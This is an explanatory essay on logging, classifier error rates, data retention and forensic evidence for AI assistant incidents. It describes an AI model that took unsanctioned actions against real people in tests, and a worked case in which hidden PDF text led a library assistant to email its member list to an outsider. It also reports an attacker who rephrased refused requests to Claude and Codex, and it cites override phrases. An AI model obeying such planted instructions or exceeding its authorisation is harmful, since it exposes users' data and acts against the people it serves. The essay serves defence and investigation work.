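They first searched for familiar phrases, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and assessed whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results. The filtering was necessary because most matches from a simple search were harmless passages in research papers, security articles and teaching material that quoted prompt injections to explain them.

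Some of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. One page was written to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands that would delete the files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed and saw little sign that attackers were using the stronger methods from research published in 2025.

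Detections in the malicious categories rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google gives only the percentage, so the rise could involve dozens of pages or thousands. The search also leaves out most social media and would miss any injection that avoids the familiar phrases. A hidden line disguised as a work instruction, like the one in the library's PDF, might well avoid them. The study is good evidence that people plant instructions in public pages, but it doesn't reliably measure how many do.

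The log has to include retrieved text as well as user messages. If the assistant fetched one of these pages, a log of user messages alone would contain only a polite request for a summary. The log also has to include the results that tools return, because an attacker can put an instruction in a calendar entry or an email as easily as in a web page. A hash and an address may be enough for a document that the library controls. An outside web page needs more, because its owner can change it an hour later, so the software should save a copy if anything flags the page.

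### What a flag is worth

The classifier in the example sounds accurate, but most of its flags are wrong. Of the million requests, 1,000 are adversarial and 999,000 are not:

$$\text{true flags} = 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950$$

$$\text{false flags} = 0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 9{,}990$$

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.7\%$$

The reason is that ordinary requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high catch rate on the small one. The rarer the attacks, the worse this gets, although the classifier hasn't changed:

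| Adversarial requests | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Catching more attacks hardly increases the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. If a classifier caught all 1,000 attacks with the same false-positive rate, that share would be about 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%.

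These rates are close to measured ones. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers for jailbreaks and injections. At the same 1% false-positive rate on English text, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, according to Meta's model card (2025). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filters on machine-written jailbreaks and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, the filters added 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused. If a classifier caught 95.6% of the libraries' attacks and wrongly flagged 0.38% of the rest, about one flag in five would be correct.

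Catch rates also depend on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. An operator should therefore treat 95% as the catch rate for attackers who haven't studied the classifier.

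Vendors often publish a different number, the rate at which their safeguards intervene. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says in under 5% of sessions, Fable 5 hands over to an older model after a query about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. This figure doesn't show how many of those sessions were harmless. Finding out requires reading a sample of them.

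At two minutes each, the libraries' 10,940 flags would take one person about nine working weeks to review, most of it spent reading innocent messages. Reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every attack may also start to dismiss flags too quickly. If the assistant reads ten web pages per request and the classifier checks those too, the same 1% error rate would add roughly 100,000 false flags a year, which is more than any library has the staff to review.

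A second check greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a slower, more accurate model checks only the flagged requests, keeping 90% of the real attacks and dismissing 95% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive 855 attacks and about 500 false alarms, so 63% of the flags would be correct, but another 95 attacks would be missed. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true, since both could easily flag a security article that quotes an injection. Google's study used the same sequence of a crude search, a model and human readers, and the researchers still describe it as incomplete.

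False flags also reduce privacy. A flag usually means that an employee may read the message and that the operator keeps it longer. In the example, 9,990 harmless requests would lose their ordinary protection so that the libraries could catch 950 attacks. Requests on sensitive subjects, such as a member's question about overdoses, are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. An unreviewed flag should expire quickly, and a reviewer who clears a flag should return the message to the ordinary deletion schedule.

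### How long providers keep content

Most operators rent a model from one of a few companies, which keep their own logs to look for abuse. The table below lists the published log retention periods for some of the main services.

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | Deleted within 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same 2 and 7 years |
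| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | No separate period; longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" | Up to 30 days | No separate period |

An API is the connection an operator's software uses to send requests to a model. The retention periods in the table differ enough to affect an investigation. An operator that discovers an attack after six weeks could expect a copy of an ordinary prompt to still be stored by the Gemini API, but not by OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

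Anthropic's longer retention periods begin when its classifiers flag a chat as violating its policy, not when a person confirms the violation. Both periods are maximums, but the published terms don't promise earlier deletion if the flag was false. The seven years for scores make some sense, because a score reveals much less than a conversation and helps the company recognise repeat offenders, but a wrong score could also count against a user for that long.

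Providers' logs can't replace the operator's own, because they exist to help the provider enforce its rules and a library can't search them for its own incidents. However, Google offers developers separate logs for their own use. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these are on by default in some newer projects.

### Zero retention, and the argument over it

Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers once it has processed a request. Customers usually have to apply for it, and at OpenAI it covers only some features. Stored conversations and uploaded files remain until somebody deletes them, and outside services that the model calls follow their own retention rules. OpenAI also keeps any image that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report it. It may withdraw a customer's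 zero retention for particular models after warning the customer in writing.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for business customers with zero-retention agreements. It argued that these models could do more damage and that the worst misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic said its staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and that a small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after it has been flagged. Every access goes into a log the reviewers can't alter.

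Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. Customers keep the content on their own infrastructure or in encrypted storage to which only they have the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. In September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models in the meantime.

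The case for keeping inputs is strong when attackers spread their work over weeks and accounts, because a new request can be compared only with earlier ones that still exist. A human who reads the logged input can also clear a false flag, as Anthropic points out, and by the arithmetic above most flags may be false.

Those who want no retention have an equally practical case. A law firm has promised its clients confidentiality, and a hospital has legal duties to its patients. Any retained copy can leak, and they can't pass on that risk by trusting a supplier's good intentions. Anthropic says its business customers generally understood the security argument, but many still found it difficult to use models on terms that required retention.

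With the two new systems, a provider can compare requests over time without its employees reading them, which removes part of the disagreement. But both systems depend on the customer to investigate. This works when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. If the customer is the attacker, the full alert goes to the attacker, and the provider has to decide whether to close the account knowing only the alert's category and severity. The systems are also only for businesses, so users of consumer chat services don't have this option.

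The library holds its own log, so its members have to trust the library itself. If it buys zero retention from its provider, that log may be the only record of an attack.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists areas where a system may count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The recruiter's screening tool, which a candidate tried to fool with a hidden line in a CV, is probably high-risk, while the library's help assistant probably isn't.

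Article 12 requires that such systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes these logs must serve, which are to help identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to support the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to let the organisation that uses the system monitor how it operates.

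Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, here the recruiter using the tool, must also monitor the system in use. A recruitment company that relied on its model supplier's 30-day log would fall five months short of the minimum. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

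The Act requires logs of events relevant to the three purposes, but generally not the full text of prompts. Which events are relevant is open to interpretation. The research paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls is not enough for high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. This is one reading of the law, and regulators haven't adopted it. It suggests that a recruiter should record both the tool's recommendation and whether a person reviewed it.

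None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another delay.

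The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to both the library's kind of assistant and the recruiter's. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may hold only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. A related principle limits how long it may keep data in a form that identifies people. The GDPR doesn't set a specific retention period for security logs. It recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so an operator can log attacks without asking each user's consent, but must be able to explain why it needs each kind of data and for how long.

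A specific task justifies a retention period better than the chance that the data might be needed one day. A library in the EU might keep the content of all requests for 30 days to catch attacks that develop slowly, confirmed attacks for a year to recognise them if they return, and records without content for six months. The library would find it harder to justify keeping every member's questions for a year on the grounds that 1 in 1,000 was hostile. Messages about health, religion or sexuality need even more care, since people do tell chatbots about these things and the GDPR gives such data extra protection.

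The two laws conflict less than people often assume. The six-month minimum applies to event logs, which can usually record that the system ranked a CV or called a tool without storing a second copy of the CV.

### A court order and a bankruptcy

A court order can prevent an operator from following its deletion schedule. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know whether people had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls, and feared that the evidence was being lost.

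Courts routinely tell parties to a lawsuit not to destroy evidence, and the publishers had no other way to see what ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September, but those OpenAI had already set aside remained available for the case. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

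The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI never stored their content. Its terms had always allowed longer retention where the law required it, but few people who pressed "delete" are likely to have considered this.

A company that goes bankrupt may try to sell its logs. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and proposed to sell its assets, including its users' conversations. Anews' *42 US attorneys general seek to block sale* (2026) reports that the data came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats concerned self-harm and mental health. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to block the sale on the proposed terms, arguing that the company had promised not to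 sell this data and that the terms didn't oblige a buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or users' deletion requests. If the court allowed a sale, they wanted it to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

A bankrupt company has to raise what it can for its creditors, and a chat service is presumably worth more with its users' history. But the first bidder was a company formed in November, the day before Character.AI selected it, and its backers had not been named publicly. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* adds that the data for sale included internal risk ratings of accounts Character.AI had flagged. The ratings were presumably created as a safety measure, but if false flags are as common as the earlier arithmetic suggests, some would describe people who had done nothing wrong.

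## What each record should contain

A risk rating like the ones Character.AI kept is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier produced it, what input it received and whether anybody checked the result. Someone who opens the library's log six months after the PDF arrived will have only the fields the software recorded at the time, so those fields should answer the questions that person will ask.

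### The fields and their questions

The software should record when the request arrived, when each tool ran and when the answer was sent, all in one time zone, so that the order of events is clear. It should also give the request an identifier and repeat it in every related entry, to show which entries belong together.

The account and session fields show whose credentials the sender used. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks for the account, its role, the sign-in method and, where possible, the network address or device. None of these identifies the sender, but an unfamiliar device is a reason to suspect stolen credentials. A conversation identifier lets a reviewer reassemble the messages of a slow attack.

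Rerunning a request requires the exact model version. Software often requests a model by a general name, and the provider runs a particular dated version. In an example from *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database vendor Greptime, the software requests gpt-4o and gets a response from gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The record should include both names, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

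The system instructions show what rules the assistant had at the time, and the list of available tools shows what it was able to do. To avoid copying both into every record, the operator can store each version once and log its number.

The record should then list every other item in the context window and its provenance (where it came from and how it got there). Each entry should include an identifier, the kind of item (user message, upload, retrieved document or tool result), who supplied it, and a hash that identifies the exact version. Without this list, an investigator who finds a hostile sentence can't tell whether the member typed it or a stranger planted it.

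The record of a tool call should contain the tool's name, its arguments (the details the model filled in, such as a recipient), the result, and the amount of data returned. Redacting the arguments can remove important evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) publishes a sample entry for a search of software issues that redacts the arguments and keeps a short summary of the result. That is sensible for a search, but the same rule applied to the library's email tool would delete the address that received the member list.

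The record should state what each safety check concluded and on what basis. Microsoft provides code that writes a separate entry for every check, attached to the operation it protects, with the decision and an optional reason. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to have a risk category and a severity, but makes the score and the policy version optional. An operator should record both anyway, along with the classifier's version and threshold, because the same score may mean different things in different versions of the classifier. The record should also distinguish a check that passed from one that never ran.

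The outcome field should show whether the system refused, complied, partly complied, called a tool or failed. Ordinary status codes don't show this, because a refusal and instructions for poisoning someone can both end with the status "stop", which means only that the model finished writing.

Human reviewers add their judgement last, sometimes weeks after the rest of the record. They should put it in a new entry with their name or number, so that the classifier's original result stays visible beside the correction.

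### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Operators can use OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI to name many of the fields above. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises telemetry, the data software emits about its own running, so that one company's monitoring product can read what another company's program recorded.

The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a start time, an end time, an identifier, the identifier of its parent (the operation that started it) and a set of named values called attributes. The spans from one request form a trace. The library's would look roughly like this:

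```
invoke_agent library-assistant
├── chat                         the model asks for the member list
├── execute_tool open_document   the software opens it
├── chat                         the model asks to send an email
├── execute_tool send_email      the mail software sends it
└── chat                         the model writes the summary
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each attribute a requirement level. These are the ones that matter most to an investigator:

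| Attribute | Contents | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation, such as chat or execute_tool | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the software asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | The length of the input | Recommended |
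| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The system instructions | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The words that went in and came out | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The documents the software retrieved | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the model asked the tool to do, and what came back | Opt-in |

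"Opt-in" means the software leaves the attribute out unless the operator turns it on. Even then, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. Those don't show who wrote the document or whether anyone has edited it since, so an operator that cares about provenance has to add its own fields.

Safety decisions also lack standard attributes. In May 2026 the developer eeee2345 proposed a set for threat detection in *OTEP*: the matching rule, the rule set's version, a severity, and an action (allow, block, warn or ask a person). A maintainer asked for the discussion to continue elsewhere in the project, and the developer closed the proposal the same day.

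### Nothing, on the span, or outside

OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for content capture, which means storing the text of prompts and answers in addition to metadata. By default, the software records no content. It can instead write the content into the span's attributes, or store it separately and keep only a reference on the span.

With the default, the library's trace would show that the assistant ran the email tool at a certain time and that the tool reported no error. It would omit the recipient, the attachment, the member's question and the text of the PDF. An investigator could tell that the assistant had sent an email, but not whether the member had asked for it.

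The one faint clue would be the input token count, which should jump between the first and second model calls, when the member list entered the context window. But Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that providers count differently. OpenAI's figure includes cached tokens, which the provider has kept from an earlier call, while Anthropic's main input figure leaves them out. The OpenTelemetry figure should be the total, so software that copies Anthropic's number unchanged could make a long context look short.

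OpenTelemetry's default is still reasonable. Most people install it to find out why a request was slow or expensive, and it would be bad if doing so also stored members' medical questions. The default becomes a problem when an operator assumes that the same installation will serve as its security log.

The easiest way to record content is to write it onto the span. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and privacy law either doesn't apply or permits the storage, for example in a test environment. In production, prompts may exceed the monitoring product's size limits. The software may then truncate them, which could remove an instruction on the third page of a PDF. Greptime adds that anyone with access to the traces can read the content, which at many companies includes every engineer on call.

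OpenTelemetry recommends storing content outside the trace in production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. Engineers keep access to the trace, while a smaller group can access the restricted copy, which contains the unaltered payload and has its own deletion schedule. Greptime says most teams in production adopt this arrangement, but it gives no figures and sells a database that can hold the content.

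As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not yet documented a common way to record references to externally stored content, though its text included a note to do so. Each operator therefore has to choose a format and make sure investigators can follow it. When the stored content is deleted on schedule, the record should keep the deletion date, or a later reader may suspect that someone removed evidence.

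Sampling can leave records incomplete. To save money, many installations keep only some traces, and the software may choose which to keep when an operation begins, before anyone can know that it will end with an email to a stranger. OpenTelemetry's upload mechanism is meant to run whether or not the trace is kept, so the library could have a stored copy of the PDF's text but no span connecting it to the email. The simplest fix is to exempt requests from sampling if the assistant could use tools that send data out.

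### A standard that is still moving

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI aren't finished. In June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of its general conventions, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository and replaced the old page with *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. Holloran wrote on 4 December that everything there still had the status "Development", so attribute names can change.

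Greptime's guide, from May, calls the setting for content capture `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, while Holloran calls it `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` and lists different values for it. An operator that sets the wrong one for its software could fail to store prompts for months without noticing. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, a consultancy's assessment, recommends pinning the version in use and planning for renamed attributes. It would also be wise to send a test request after every upgrade and check that its content arrives in storage.

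### Which document led to which action

A trace shows the order of an agent's steps but not why the agent took them because, as Wang points out, the spans don't expose a model's private reasoning. The library's trace would show that the PDF entered the context before the email was sent, but the member's question and the system instructions did too, so the order alone wouldn't show which of them led to the email.

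The investigator can narrow this down by taking the recipient's address from the email tool's arguments and searching every item in the context for it. If the address appears only on the third page of the PDF, the assistant almost certainly got it from the PDF. The search works only if the software kept the arguments in full and labelled each item with its source. It would fail against a subtler instruction, such as one telling the assistant to reply to whoever sent the last message.

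An agent's actions are harder to trace when they cross between systems. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to other software. Greptime explains that the agent and the tool's server each produce a separate trace, and the two can be joined only if both sides pass along a shared identifier. If the library's mail service ignored that identifier, staff would have to match the two logs by time.

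Each record should show who authorised an action as well as what caused it. The library's email involves at least three identities: the member who asked for a summary, the assistant, and the service account that the mail software recognises. If the log holds only the service account, all the assistant's emails appear to have the same author. Microsoft's code requires the agent's identity and makes the human user optional. Some agents run on a schedule with no user present, but the user field should then contain "none", because a blank could also mean that the software failed to record the user.

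The record should also show what permission applied. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that sits between agents and their tools and logs the identity behind each call and whether the call completed, failed or was denied by a policy. The Isle of Man centre also wants to know whether a person approved the call. In the library's case, the member had authorised a summary, and the library had given the assistant general permission to send email. Nobody had approved this email, and the library's rules didn't require approval.

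### Government guidance and OWASP's advice

The Isle of Man centre's list is long and specific to AI. Besides the fields above, it includes where the output went (a web page, an email template, a program that runs code) and changes to the system, such as a new plugin or wider permissions. Those changes belong in separate entries because a record of an attack would not show, for example, that someone had given the assistant access to the member list before the attack.

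OWASP is more cautious about storing content and prefers hashes to the text of retrieved documents. The Isle of Man centre prefers to log the prompt or a redacted version of it. When full prompts are too sensitive to store, it suggests logging a hash with the time, user and model.

The centre's fallback of keeping only a hash doesn't fit well with the rest of its guidance. The centre tells investigators to find out what prompts were used, and they can't learn that from a hash alone. Redaction preserves more, but the centre suggests masking personal information, and an automatic filter would probably mask the attacker's email address too.

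Keeping the hash and identifier in the log and the full text in restricted storage satisfies most of both sets of advice. The centre's list omits the classifier's score for each request and the reviewer's later decision, both of which the library would want. OWASP's advice to separate established facts from inference is a good reason to record the score and the decision separately.

### The library's record

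Here is a complete record of the request, with invented details. In place of the payload, it gives RC-2, a reference to the restricted copy. For each field, the right-hand column gives a question that nobody could answer from the record without it.

| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Times (UTC) | 14 October 2026: request 14:02:11, answer 14:02:31 | Did the email leave before or after the upload? |
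| Identifiers | Request 48213, trace 7f3a | Do the upload and the email belong to the same request? |
| Account | Member 20417, signed in by password from a known device | Whom should the library ask about the PDF? |
| Session | Conversation 9921, first message | Had anyone asked the assistant about its email tool beforehand? |
| Model and settings | Asked for "example-model"; "example-model-2026-09-01" answered; temperature 0.3 | Would the version that failed fail again? |
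| System instructions and tools | Instructions version 14, tool list version 6 | Had the library told the assistant not to share the list? |
| Context: user message | Typed by the member; text at RC-1 | Did the member ask for the email? |
| Context: upload | PDF from the member, original author unknown; hash on file; text at RC-2 | Where did the instruction come from? |
| Context: library document | Member list, version of 12 October; added by the first tool call | Whose details did the assistant expose? |
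| First tool call | Open document, 14:02:15, success, 3,412 rows | How did the list get into the context? |
| Second tool call | Send email, 14:02:19, list attached, one outside recipient; address at RC-3 | Where did the list go? |
| Tool results | Mail software returned a success message | Did the mail software accept the email? |
| Authority | Service account "assistant-tools"; no approval required | Which permission should the library withdraw? |
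| Safety decision | Injection classifier 3.2 read the PDF; score 0.31, threshold 0.80; allowed | Did the classifier miss the attack, or did it never run? |
| Output | Four-paragraph summary, shown on the website; text at RC-4 | Could the member have noticed anything? |
| Outcome | Complied: called both tools | Did the assistant follow the instruction or refuse it? |
| Human judgement | 16 October, reviewer 2: indirect prompt injection, hidden text; ATLAS 2026 | Has a person confirmed the attack? |
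| Summary | Hidden text in an uploaded file directed the assistant to email the member list outside the library | What happened, for a reader with no access to the restricted copies? |

The reviewer added the outcome, the judgement and the summary two days later, but kept the classifier's label of "allowed". Replacing it with "attack" would have cost the library an example of what the classifier misses. The summary leaves out the instruction's wording so that staff can share it without spreading the attack.

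The library could use other records to make up for some missing fields. Its mail server probably logged the recipient's address. If the trace identifier were missing, staff could match the upload to the email by time, provided that few other people were using the assistant that afternoon. The classifier's score is harder to replace. If the vendor has since updated the classifier, running the PDF through it again would give the new version's score, and staff still wouldn't know why the old version let the file through.

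## What a log entry can and cannot prove

The reviewer who closed the library's record called the PDF an indirect prompt injection. That is a sound judgement about the file, but other people will have further questions. The library's insurer will ask whether the member list reached anyone. The police will ask who wrote the white line, and the member will want to know whether the library suspects them of it. The record is much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

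### Seven claims about one text

An investigator may want to make any of the claims below, which run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs | Commonest false inference |
|---|---|---|
| This text arrived | The payload, or a hash that matches a surviving copy | Whoever sent the text also wrote it |
| The model processed it | A list of what was in the context window, and the model's answer to that request | The user uploaded it, so the model read it |
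| It uses a known technique | The full wording, and a definition from a named version of a catalogue | A classifier flagged it, so it is an attack |
| Its author meant harm | Conduct outside the text, such as retries, choice of target, or a contract | The system refused, so the author was malicious |
| It caused the outcome | Replays with and without the text, or a detail found nowhere else | The outcome came later, so the text caused it |
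| Damage followed | Records from whoever received the data or suffered the loss | The tool reported success, so somebody was harmed |
| A named person did it | Evidence that puts that person at the keyboard | The account holder did it |

The order is only rough, because a later claim doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. For example, the library can prove that the PDF caused the email without knowing why someone wrote the line.

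An upload entry shows that a file reached the library's server, but it doesn't prove that the model received all of the text. The software may have cut the text to fit the context window, or a safety check may have rejected the request before the model ran. The assistant emailed an address that appears only on the PDF's third page, which is better evidence that the model received that page.

Two people can settle the third claim by comparing the text with a catalogue's definition. A classifier's flag is weaker evidence because it only records how the classifier labelled the text, and most flags are wrong when attacks are rare. Classifiers also miss attacks, as the library's did when it let the PDF through.

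### What a refusal shows

A refusal shows that the system declined a request in those words at that moment, but it reveals little about the person who made the request. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a real attacker's logs, which OALABS Research described in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026).

The attacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack other companies. He ran two coding agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both saved their session logs there. The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the server. The directory held logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, including his prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any notices that a request had violated the provider's policy.

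There were ten such notices, nine from Claude and one from Codex. At least 99% of the sessions contained none, so an analyst who searched only for refusals would have missed nearly everything the criminal did. The researchers also set off several policy violations when they used Claude to build a tool for reading his logs. Nobody counted the researchers' harmless requests, so their refusal rate can't be compared with his. Still, these cases show that a determined criminal may rarely be refused and that refusals also happen to people doing honest work.

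An investigator can learn much more from reading refused requests than from counting them. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, most of the policy violations came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. A legitimate security tester has little reason to ask that.

The attacker framed all his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. When a model refused, he reworded the request less aggressively and emphasised the authorisation more. Thousands of honest professionals use the same words every day. OALABS Research says that often the only difference between a legitimate exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report, and a prompt can't show that.

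### What a claim of authorisation is worth

A short calculation shows how far such a claim should move an investigator. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose that 10% of sessions that use security-testing language are malicious. Users claim to have authorisation in 80% of the malicious sessions and in 60% of the legitimate ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, 100 are malicious and 80 of those contain the claim. The other 900 are legitimate, and 540 of those contain it. The probability that a session with the claim is malicious is therefore:

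$$\frac{80}{80 + 540} \approx 12.9\%$$

The claim raises the probability only slightly, from 10% to about 13%, because both groups make it often and the change depends on the ratio between their rates, 80 to 60. It would be a mistake to treat the phrase as proof of innocence or, after reading the OALABS case, as a sign of guilt.

Now suppose the investigator finds that the session's target is outside the scope the client agreed to have tested. This happens in 70% of malicious sessions and 2% of legitimate ones, a ratio of 35 to 1. The simplest way to combine the two clues is to start with the odds of malice, 10 to 90, and multiply by each ratio:

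$$\frac{10}{90} \times \frac{80}{60} \times \frac{70}{2} \approx 5.19$$

$$\text{probability} = \frac{5.19}{1 + 5.19} \approx 84\%$$

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent within each group. This means that malicious users who claim authorisation stray out of scope as often as malicious users who don't, and the same goes for legitimate users. This may well be false. A tester with a large contract might be more likely to mention it, and also more likely to be working from a long list of addresses that includes an outdated one.

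With these figures, though, the assumption can't overstate the probability of malice by much, which is the error that would hurt an innocent user. Only 18 of the 900 legitimate sessions have a target outside the scope. Even if all 18 also contain the claim, and only 50 malicious sessions contain both clues, the fewest the percentages allow, the probability is still 50 out of 68, or about 74%.

The 2% matters much more. Clients move servers and testers mistype addresses, and if legitimate testers strayed out of scope in 10% of sessions, the answer would drop from 84% to 51%. The starting figure matters too, because if only 1% of the sessions were malicious, both clues together would give about 32%. An operator using this kind of calculation has to estimate the rates from properly investigated cases, and should try several values before trusting the result.

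The useful clue, that the target is out of scope, also comes from outside the log, because nobody can tell this from a prompt without checking the contract or phoning the client. About one in six sessions with both clues would still be legitimate. Together, the clues seem enough to justify suspending a session while somebody phones the client, but not enough to justify reporting a customer to the police.

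### Replaying a request

An investigator can test whether a text caused an outcome by replaying the request with the same model version, context and settings, and with harmless stand-ins for the tools. A replay is most useful with a comparison. The library could run the request with the PDF as it arrived, then again with only the white line removed. If the assistant emailed the member list in 17 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it (these figures are also invented), the library would have strong evidence that the line caused the emails.

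One run of each kind would prove much less, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but often doesn't remove it. Small numerical differences in how a provider's computers process a request can still change a word, and then everything after it.

A failure to reproduce the attack is easy to misread. Suppose the library replays the original request 20 times and the assistant never sends the email. If the true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that probability 5%:

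$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

An attack that fails in all 20 replays could still work about one time in seven, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 replays without a success. An attacker using best-of-N jailbreaking may need only a 1 in 200 chance per attempt, and a prompt with that success rate would fail all 20 replays about 90% of the time.

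A successful replay shows that the text can produce the outcome, but it doesn't quite prove that the text did so in the original incident. The original model version may no longer be available, or the web page the assistant read may have changed. The stand-in tools used in the replay also have to return believable results.

### Testing what caused a model's behaviour

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used replays to test an explanation that a model had written in its transcript. During the institute's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. The model wrote in its reasoning that these people were simulated. Someone who read only the transcript could reasonably have concluded that the model had simply made a factual mistake.

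If a mistake caused the behaviour, correcting the mistake should stop it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the key action and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs they let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its tool calls. In others they instead asked it whether going ahead would cause harm.

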